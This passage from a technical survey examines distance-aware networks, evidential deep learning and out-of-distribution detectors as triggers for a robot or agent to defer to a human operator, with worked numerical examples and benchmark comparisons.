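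Postels and colleagues suggest that this is why a stronger constraint did not help. A network that classifies surfaces well must learn to ignore some information, such as lighting. But the training data show only which differences are irrelevant to familiar surfaces, not which ones will matter on ice.

### Later repairs

One response is to take the features from an earlier layer, before they collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for networks that have already finished training:

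1. For each layer, divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapse.
2. Among the layers above 0.2, choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy.
3. Compress that layer's features and fit a density model to them, as in DDU.

For example, if one class has feature values 1 and 3 and the other has 7 and 9, the variance within classes is 1 and the total variance is 10. The ratio is 0.1, so the layer has collapsed.

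The tests used networks trained on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. For a network without residual connections, the method raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. For one with residual connections, the AUROC was already 0.99, so there was almost no room for improvement. The method needs no retraining, but its test for collapse uses only familiar data. A layer that preserves variation among dry pavements can pass this test even if it discards the features that distinguish ice.

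Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, drop the Lipschitz constraint and compare features with a set of learned prototypes. They argue that a small Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse because it concentrates the outputs around their average. But this confuses scale with collapse, since a network that multiplies every input by 0.01 also concentrates its outputs yet preserves all relative distances. Their proof that the new features preserve distance gives only an upper bound, which a network with constant output would also satisfy.

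*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adapts spectral normalization to vision transformers, a common type of image network, by constraining only a small output module. The method assumes that pre-training has kept the rest of the network from collapsing. Designers can test the final network's distance awareness, but checking it for every possible input is generally infeasible, so *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a sampled measure of how reliably uncertainty rises as test points get farther from the nearest training example.

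Even with these repairs, a single network cannot represent several competing explanations of the data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* attributes this limitation to the whole family of methods. Such a network may detect that the robot is far from its training data, but unlike an ensemble, it cannot show that the data support two definite and opposite predictions.

### Deferring to an expert

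Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on deferral, using about 750 records from an infant health program. The model predicted how much each individual would benefit from a treatment and deferred the most uncertain cases to an expert. The table compares the error on the remaining cases with the error after deferring the same number at random. "Shift" marks a harder version in which the training and test cases differed more.

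| Method | 10% deferred: random | 10% deferred: by uncertainty | Shift, 50% deferred: random | Shift, 50% deferred: by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| MC dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

DUE had the lowest error throughout. In the easier version, its uncertainty was also the best guide to which cases to defer, cutting the error by 47 percent, compared with 33 percent for the ensemble. Under shift, deferral cut the error by 36 percent with DUE and 45 percent with dropout, so DUE's lead there came from better predictions rather than a better choice of when to defer.

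The recommendations in this test did not affect which situations came next, whereas a robot's decisions do. Jimenez and Katzfuss suggest future work on applying their method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions.

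## Can a network be trained to state its own epistemic uncertainty?

Evidential deep learning, like the distance-aware methods of the previous section, uses one pass through one network, but it trains that network to output a second-order distribution directly. This distribution gives both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K outcomes. One formula for it, which *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses, is e_k = ln(1 + exp(f_k)), where f_k is the network's raw score. The evidence determines the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities:

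α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k.

The predicted probability of outcome k is α_k/S, and the epistemic score is the vacuity, K/S. These formulas come from subjective logic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a logic with an explicit way to express "I don't know". Each outcome receives a belief of e_k/S, and the vacuity is the belief not assigned to any outcome.

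Suppose the delivery robot has to predict whether its wheels will grip or slip.

| Evidence for grip and slip | Parameters | Predicted chance of grip | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 49 and 49 | (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 98 and 0 | (99, 1) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The prediction is the same in the first two rows, but (1, 1) treats every chance of gripping from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while (50, 50) puts the chance close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot defers only in the first case. Vacuity, unlike mutual information, is highest for complete ignorance. However, because both parameters are at least 1, the distribution never has two peaks, so it cannot express the belief that a surface either always grips or always slips.

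### The training objectives

The network has to learn how much evidence to output from examples that record only what happened. Let y be a vector with a 1 for the recorded outcome and 0 elsewhere. Sensoy and colleagues' loss for one example is

E[‖y − p‖²] + λ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)),

where E averages over probabilities p drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. The first term is the average squared error of those probabilities. The second is the regularizer, in which α̃ is a copy of α with the recorded outcome's parameter reset to 1. It therefore penalizes only evidence for outcomes that did not happen. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, explain that this counteracts patterns that support one class but also appear in examples of another. The weight λ rises from near 0 to 1 as training proceeds.

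A continuous quantity such as stopping distance has no finite list of outcomes, and *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on Earth system science, notes that "I don't know" then has no explicit definition. Amini and colleagues adapted the method in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). Their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a belief about the mean μ and variance σ² of the outcome:

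μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β).

The prediction is γ, and ν acts like the number of observations behind it. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). Averaging over the belief gives a Student-t distribution for the outcome, a bell curve with heavier tails. In the form given by *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024), it has center γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The loss is

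−ln St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

Here the regularizer multiplies the size of the error by the amount of evidence the network outputs, so it penalizes a large error most when the evidence is also high.

### Why outcomes cannot teach ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, raised a basic objection to this kind of training. It runs as follows:

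1. A network can learn ordinary probabilities from outcomes because the outcomes follow the true probabilities p\*, and a loss such as log loss is lowest on average when the prediction equals p\*.
2. A second-order distribution describes the learner's knowledge, not the world. It should be wide after two tosses of a coin and narrow after 2,000, although the coin is the same.
3. No training example records how wide it should be. To learn the width as it learns p\*, the network would need a sample of different probabilities for the same input, but p\* has only one value there.
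4. The loss can therefore compare the second-order distribution only with an outcome, and nothing ensures that the distribution with the lowest loss is the one that describes the learner's knowledge.

Sensoy and colleagues' loss shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a coin has landed heads in exactly half of its tosses, and the network outputs the parameters (c, c). Without the regularizer, the average loss is

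0.5 + 0.5/(2c + 1).

The loss is 0.667 for (1, 1) and 0.505 for (50, 50), and it keeps falling as c grows. The network therefore minimizes its loss by reporting infinite evidence, however many times the coin has been tossed. The same holds for any convex loss averaged in this way, because spreading the probabilities around their mean cannot reduce the average loss.

The regularizer prevents the network from reporting infinite evidence, but the regularizer's weight then determines how much evidence it reports. The table gives the lowest-loss output for the same coin.

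| Weight λ | Best parameters | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | (2.8, 2.8) | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | (25, 25) | 0.04 |

These values do not depend on the number of tosses either. The loss includes the penalty once for every example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples. In Bayesian inference the prior counts only once, so more data gradually outweigh it.

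In a simulation by Bengs and colleagues, the entropy of the best second-order distribution after ten tosses of a fair coin rose from 0 to 9.96 bits, out of a possible 9.97, as λ increased from 0.00001 to 10. When λ was 0.1 or more, the entropy did fall with more tosses, which suggests that the simulation counted the penalty once rather than for every toss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the proofs wrongly set the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution to 0 instead of minus infinity. The coin calculation above depends on neither the simulation nor those proofs.

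### Could a better loss solve the problem?

A sequel, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), examined whether any loss function could reward a learner for reporting its epistemic uncertainty truthfully. Such a loss would be strictly proper, meaning that the learner minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its actual second-order belief.

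A loss that depends on one outcome at a time cannot make honest reporting of epistemic uncertainty the only best choice for every learner. Suppose one learner believes (1, 1) and another believes (50, 50). Both assign grip a probability of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. The same reports are therefore best for both, even though honest learners would report different beliefs.

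Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions no loss is even proper. A loss is proper if honesty is merely among the best choices. The theorem is too strong, because with two outcomes, the squared error of the average prediction meets one set of their conditions and is proper. That loss doesn't help a designer, though, because it is the same for (1, 1) and (50, 50).

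Repeated observations of exactly the same situation would provide the missing information. Two outcomes match with probability 2/3 under (1, 1), because the surface probably makes one outcome more likely than the other, but with probability 0.505 under (50, 50). However, Bengs and colleagues point out that training data usually contain at most one observation of each input, and a robot rarely records the same scene twice.

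### What trained networks report

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examined a second type of loss, which scores only the average prediction. Amini and colleagues' method belongs to this type. Without a regularizer, many different outputs then fit the data equally well. In the regression case, take γ = 0 and α = 2:

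| ν | β | Squared scale | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Both rows give the same Student-t distribution, so no data can distinguish them, yet their epistemic variances differ by a factor of 50. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which uses evidential regression in physics, describes the same degeneracy. The regularizer does distinguish them, but it always favors the smaller ν, because its penalty on any error grows with ν. β can therefore shrink along with ν until the network attributes all the variance to ignorance, even if it is all noise.

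To test evidential networks in practice, Jürgens and colleagues compared them with the spread of predictions that ordinary networks produce when each trains on a fresh sample of data. They concede that this spread is not the uniquely correct measure of ignorance, since it depends on the type of network and how it is trained. But it reflects how much the prediction would change with different data.

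In their experiment, a network predicted a yes-or-no outcome from one number x. The training data covered x from 0 to 0.5, and the chance of "yes" varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained 100 ordinary networks on separate samples and used the spread of their predictions as a reference for the evidential networks' output, for x from 0 to 1. With Sensoy's type of loss and no regularizer, the evidential networks showed almost no epistemic uncertainty at any x. A regularizer widened their distributions, but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. No regularizer weight from 0 to 0.5 removed the difference. With the second type of loss and no regularizer, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples gave widely different amounts of evidence.

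Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as setting an uncertainty budget. The regularizer's weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and the network only distributes this total among them. The scores can therefore rank inputs by uncertainty, but their absolute size has no fixed meaning.

Shen and colleagues calculated exactly what several popular versions of the method learn. These versions use log loss and penalize all the evidence, including evidence for the correct outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the parameters approach

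α_k = 1 + p\*(k|x)/λ.

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. With two outcomes and λ = 0.01, S is 102 for every familiar input, so the vacuity stays at 0.02 no matter how much the robot practices. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

The estimated noise is also wrong. For a surface that always grips, the expected entropy should be zero. The formula instead gives (101, 1) at λ = 0.01, which has an expected entropy of 0.05 nats, and (11, 1) at λ = 0.1, which has an expected entropy of 0.25 nats.

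In the original version, vacuity also rises with noise. With the penalty at its full weight of 1, a fair coin has a vacuity of 0.89 even after unlimited tosses. But vacuity can fall to almost 0 for a surface that always grips, because the penalty never applies to evidence for gripping. The network would therefore treat a pedestrian who might turn either way as unfamiliar.

Davies and colleagues trained 90 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of its images that the network labelled correctly. The correlation was −0.998, so the digits that the networks mislabelled most often also had the highest uncertainty. Two related methods that also train on unfamiliar examples had much weaker correlations, of −0.49 and −0.40.

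On film reviews, Davies and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the total evidence S, without the review or the predicted label, could tell positive reviews from negative ones with 94 percent accuracy, matching the network itself. This was surprising because a measure of ignorance should not indicate whether a reviewer liked the film. In the same test on the ten digits, accuracy was 38 percent, well above chance but far below the network's 98 percent. They attribute the effect to the regularizer. The two methods that trained on unfamiliar examples showed little or none of it, but they also used different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

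### Is a useful ranking enough for a trigger?

Defenders can point to the method's practical results. Sensoy and colleagues reported "unprecedented success" in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and Gao and colleagues emphasize that one pass takes much less computation than an ensemble. The critics largely accept that the scores can be useful. Jürgens and colleagues note that detection needs only relative uncertainty, and Shen and colleagues say that practitioners can still use evidential networks as efficient detectors. On their account, the total evidence S works as a familiarity score, and its statistical interpretation adds little. In tests with CIFAR-10 photographs and four unfamiliar datasets, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved detection, although its only effect is to raise the evidence for familiar images.

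Training on familiar inputs does not guarantee even a good ranking, because it does not control the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's raw scores can grow without limit far from the training data. If one score rises to 500, the formula above gives about 500 units of evidence, and with two outcomes the vacuity falls to about 0.004 or lower.

Some revised methods address this. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar examples, for which the target is no evidence. Posterior networks calculate the evidence by multiplying the number of examples by the density of the training data around the input's features. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for either on real images. Prior networks were sensitive to the choice of architecture, and the density models in posterior networks could perform badly even with a moderate number of features.

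A good ranking is enough for an operator who reviews a day's recorded decisions and has time for only the ten most uncertain. But a robot on the pavement has to compare each score with a threshold before it sees the next one. By Shen and colleagues' formula, familiar inputs have a vacuity of 0.02 at λ = 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 seems reasonable. If the designer retrains the network with λ = 0.1, the vacuity of familiar inputs rises to 0.17 and the robot defers everywhere, even if the order of the scores has not changed.

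The designer can fix that by resetting the threshold on familiar data after each retraining. Similarly, *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses evidential quantities in conformal prediction, which sets its threshold from held-out cases and needs only the order of the scores. But conformal prediction's usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

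A threshold chosen in one environment may not work in another. Suppose the robot stops whenever vacuity exceeds 0.1. In a new city where safe surfaces have a vacuity of 0.2 and dangerous ones 0.3, it would never drive. If the values were 0.04 and 0.08, it would never stop, even though vacuity ranks the surfaces perfectly in both cases. A threshold can carry over only if a given score implies about the same risk in both places, and a good AUROC in each place does not show that. Ensembles have this problem too, but their disagreement at least tends to shrink as they learn from more data.

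Shen and colleagues address this by giving the network the information that single outcomes lack. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, which gives each input a set of different predicted probabilities, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of those predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and classification errors, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Training takes more computation because the designer has to train all the ordinary networks first, but the robot still needs only one pass per decision.

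The evidential network inherits any error on which the original networks agree. It also learns how much they disagree only on the training inputs, so its output on ice is still an extrapolation. A designer should therefore check that its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs where the original networks disagree.

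## Can out-of-distribution detection show that a policy has left its competence?

Many of the tests so far checked whether a score could distinguish familiar images from those of another dataset. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to identify inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The operator of a delivery robot needs to know when the robot's policy has left its competence, the range of situations it handles well enough. The robot could defer by calling the operator whenever an OOD detector flags an input, but an input being unlike the training data does not establish whether the policy can handle it well enough.

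| Situation | Unlike the training data? | Model unsure? | Policy fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement freshly painted orange that grips as usual | Yes | No | No |
| A familiar bollard the robot can pass on either side | No | Yes | No |
| A common type of kerb whose height the network always underestimates | No | No | Yes |

An out-of-distribution detector can identify every unfamiliar scene and still miss most of a policy's failures. Suppose 100 of a robot's next 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the policy fails in 10 of those and in 30 of the familiar ones. The failure rate is three times as high in unfamiliar scenes, so unfamiliarity helps predict failure. But a detector that flagged every unfamiliar scene and no others would call the operator 100 times, 90 of them needlessly, and miss 30 of the 40 failures.

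### Five scores for unfamiliarity

In the formulas below, f_k(x) is a network's raw score for class k, p_k(x) is the softmax probability of that class, and h(x) stands for the features. A higher u means a less familiar input.

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability:

u(x) = 1 − max p_k(x).

The energy score uses the raw scores before the softmax removes their overall level:

u(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_k(x)).

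Raw scores of 10 and 5 give a top softmax probability of 0.993, and so do raw scores of 2 and −3. The energies are −10.01 and −2.01, and higher energy indicates a less familiar input, so only the energy score marks the second input as less familiar. The energy score fails if the highest raw score grows without limit far from the training data, as it can in a ReLU network, because the energy then keeps falling and unfamiliar inputs are scored as familiar.

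The Mahalanobis distance compares the features with the average features μ_c of each class:

u(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. If those features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

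A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for the inputs themselves, without labels, and its score is

u(x) = −ln p(x).

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to reward game-playing agents for reaching new states, uses a network t with fixed random weights. A second network g learns to imitate t on the training inputs, and the score is the imitation error:

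u(x) = ‖g(x) − t(x)‖².

The method needs no labels, but it works only if the imitation error is larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the target is t(x) = 3x and the imitator is g(x) = wx. Fitting g to a single example at x = 1 gives w = 3, so the error is zero for every x, however unfamiliar. Flexible networks usually imitate less well away from the training data, but this isn't guaranteed on ice.

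### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Likelihood can be a misleading measure of familiarity. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. An agent that deferred when likelihood was low would therefore have deferred on the familiar images first.

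"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" argues that images of house numbers have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they sit inside the familiar distribution, where the density is high. A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in familiar images and 0.5 in unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar images gives the unfamiliar ones a higher log density, by an average of 0.375 nats per number, or 1,152 nats per image.

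Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a generative model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data has its center at 0 and detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, ranks inputs simply by how large they are and reaches 0.92.

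The same conflict appears with real images. The Mahalanobis distance is in effect a generative model of the features, with one bell curve per class. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance with a trivial one, it fit ImageNet photographs less well but got better at detecting photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It failed badly at detecting close-ups of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

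One proposed fix is to measure typicality instead of density. In the simplified case above, a grey image with every value at 0 has the highest density, but its length (the square root of the summed squares) is 0, which is highly atypical because almost all familiar images have a length near 55. However, familiar images also have an average value close to 0, so the grey image is typical when judged by its average. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality also depends on a subjective choice of what to measure.

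### What a classifier never learned to notice

Most of Li and colleagues' criticism concerns detectors built on classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 photographs with 95 percent accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This is a case of feature collapse, because training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

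To estimate how much of such an error a better detector could avoid, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has this information. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images, and divided the Mahalanobis detector's error as follows:

1. The part due to indistinguishable features is 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.
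2. The part due to irrelevant features is the gain in AUROC from keeping only the feature directions that work best for the particular unfamiliar set.
3. The remainder has other causes.

Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.70, the best selection of features raises it to 0.82, and the oracle reaches 0.90. Of the total error of 0.30 (1 − 0.70), 0.10 comes from indistinguishable features (1 − 0.90), 0.12 from irrelevant ones (0.82 − 0.70) and 0.08 from other causes (0.90 − 0.82).

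In the experiment, selecting features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle showed to be avoidable. However, the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset did worse on the others than the full set of features. A designer who doesn't know what the robot will encounter therefore can't choose them in advance.

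Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call the first part of the error irreducible for any method that uses the features. Their oracle is linear, and a curved boundary might separate more of the images. Their features also come from the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may preserve differences that the last one discards, as Jimenez and Katzfuss found.

Scores based on a classifier's outputs do not reliably separate uncertainty about an image's label from uncertainty about whether the image comes from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network's outputs are uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. The scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with AUROCs of only around 0.6. Conversely, networks often gave confident predictions for pictures of striped textures, a class absent from their training data.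 Across 14 networks, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5 percent of unfamiliar ones. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the four output-based scores accepted between 83 and 96 percent of the unfamiliar examples.

These numbers would be alarming for a trigger that has to detect novelty, but they don't measure how often a policy would act wrongly. A robot that mistakes a dog for a cat will still brake for it. However, in another of Li and colleagues' tests, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. A robot that expects a dog to move like a truck may well hit it.

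### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A designer can also use outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar examples. In Li and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new kinds of image, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects photographed or processed differently. A robot trained this way might detect that a type of vehicle is new but fail to recognize a pedestrian in fog.

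Adding an explicit "unfamiliar" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar class. The network then detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines.

### Ensembles, Bayesian methods and larger models

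Li and colleagues extend their criticism to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior collapses onto a single setting of the parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the posterior contracted and detection worsened, approaching the performance of an ordinary network. They apply the same argument to deep ensembles but did not include any in this experiment.

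The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter. This is plausible for a single layer on top of fixed features, but false for the unused ice sensor in the earlier Bayesian example, because its weight keeps its full variance.

The collapse is also less damaging for deference than for OOD detection, because for deference, low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input is a problem only if the policy is wrong on that input.

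Detection improved slowly as models grew. Even for the largest of twelve models, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on objects outside ImageNet's classes, and the best of six practical detectors always did worse than the oracle. In a comparison of 54 models, those that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were generally better at detecting unfamiliar ones too. AUROC was much higher for models whose pre-training included the larger collection that supplied the unfamiliar test photographs, so part of their advantage may come from having seen more of the test objects before.

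### Is OOD detection learnable at all?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) studies when a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance, whatever the unfamiliar data are. It proves that this is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap in distribution.

A small example shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose half of all familiar images are bright and half are dim, and the robot will meet equally many familiar and unfamiliar images. If all the unfamiliar images are dim, the best rule is to flag dim images, which errs on 25 percent of images. If they are all bright, that rule errs on 75 percent, and the best rule is to flag bright images instead. The training data are identical in both situations, so no learner can tell which rule to adopt.

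Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable in some practical settings. Their results therefore do not rule out useful detectors, but a designer has to make assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. For a delivery robot, the designer could assume that these inputs will come from a list of hazards such as ice, floods and broken sensors.

### What changes when the detector watches an agent

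For an agent, the change may be in the observations or in how the world responds to its actions. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call these sensory and semantic anomalies in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. A smudge on the robot's camera is a sensory anomaly because the pavement itself hasn't changed. Ice is a semantic anomaly because the same wheel command now has a different result.

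If wet ice looks exactly like wet asphalt, a detector that examines single images cannot catch it. One that predicts the result of each action can. PEDM, a detector by Haider and colleagues, trains an ensemble of probabilistic models on normal runs and compares many sampled predictions ŝ with the next state that actually follows:

u_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖².

Because the score is the minimum error across the predictions, it is high only if none of them is close to the observed outcome. The robot can compute this score only after it has acted, when its wheels are already on the ice, but it can measure disagreement among the predictions before acting.

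Both kinds of detector can miss a change in goals. Suppose the city forbids delivery robots to cut across a certain square. The images and the wheels' response stay the same, so any detector that reads only observations and actions gives the same score as before. The robot could detect the change only if it received some signal about the new rule.

Observations also arrive in sequences. A smudge stays on the lens and distorts every image in a similar way, whereas most earlier benchmarks added fresh random noise at each step. Nasvytis and colleagues generated lasting disturbances with

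Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh noise and φ, set for example to 0.95, determines how much of the previous disturbance remains. Each disturbance may be too small to notice alone, so they accumulate the evidence with a method called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā).

A_t is the current anomaly score and Ā is its average on normal data. Suppose the average is 0.3 and a smudge raises every score to 0.4. A single-step threshold of 0.6 never triggers an alarm, but the sum S_t rises by 0.1 per step and passes a threshold of 1 at about the eleventh step. Persistent but harmless conditions, such as a long shadow, also raise the sum. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore record the highest sum reached in each of a set of normal episodes and set the threshold so that only about 1 percent of such episodes would trigger an alarm.

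Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, point out that every action an agent takes changes its later states, whereas a classifier's inputs usually come from outside. If the robot steers slightly too far left on ice, it reaches a part of the pavement where it has less training data, steers worse, and drifts further. A detector may then fire because of the robot's position rather than the ice, and by then the operator has less room to correct the error. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that researchers must evaluate detectors on whole trajectories instead of isolated inputs.

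### Benchmarks in reinforcement learning

Early benchmarks changed the physics or the observations of simple simulated tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced a detector that predicts future states from past ones and monitors its errors. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested ensembles and two dropout methods. The ensemble's highest AUROC was 0.993, when a cart had to balance a pole four times the usual length. That was the best of five trials, which averaged 0.883. On a swinging pendulum, the ensemble's highest AUROC was only 0.619.

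Nasvytis and colleagues compared PEDM, the leading detector at the time, with their own DEXTER, which computes statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations over the last ten steps. When the noise changed from independent to correlated, PEDM's average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 across three groups of tests. DEXTER did best in 30 of 32 settings, although it sometimes scored below 0.6 in a simulated robot arm. On older tests that altered actions, body masses or forces, DEXTER averaged 0.74 over ten minor changes, compared with 0.65 for PEDM, but only 0.65 over ten severe ones, where PEDM averaged 0.93. They attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe changes to the time it needs to fill its ten-step window, and suggest using both detectors.

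Mittag and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, testing eight detectors on nine artificial faults in a simulated lunar lander. Each fault began at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. The table shows averages across the faults. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, set on normal runs, and each undetected fault counts as a delay of 334 steps.

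| What the detector measures | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of the training data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence from similar paths | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
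| Accumulated deviation (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked the steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal transitions. A short delay does not always mean a detector is good, since one with frequent false alarms will soon fire by chance after a fault begins. CUSUM's poor result suggests that accumulating a score helps only if the score itself is informative.

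Sensor noise, missing readings and scrambled readings were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for the best detector. The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's motion only when the main engine fired. PEDM had the best AUROC on this fault, 0.636, but never raised an alarm within a run. Delayed readings were also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.697, because each was a normal reading from a few steps earlier.

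Mittag and colleagues also showed that a common way of testing detectors can overstate their accuracy. The detector that measures divergence from similar paths had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared steps after a fault with steps before it. But its score also rose late in runs without any fault, and when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, the AUROC fell to 0.539. Without this second comparison, a designer could install a trigger that mostly measures how long the robot has been driving.

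All these results come from one policy in one simulator, and the labels mark when a fault is present, regardless of whether the policy can cope with it. When Mittag and colleagues changed the lander's motion slightly, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, compared with 0.927 for a large change. The low figure is a weakness if the slight change makes the lander crash, but no alarm is needed if it still lands safely. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro chose only changes that made their trained policy fail, so their tests cannot show how often a detector would fire on harmless ones. To test a trigger for deferral, a designer would need to include harmful and harmless changes, record whether each run succeeds, and measure how well the score predicts failures.

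## How does a score become a decision to hand over?

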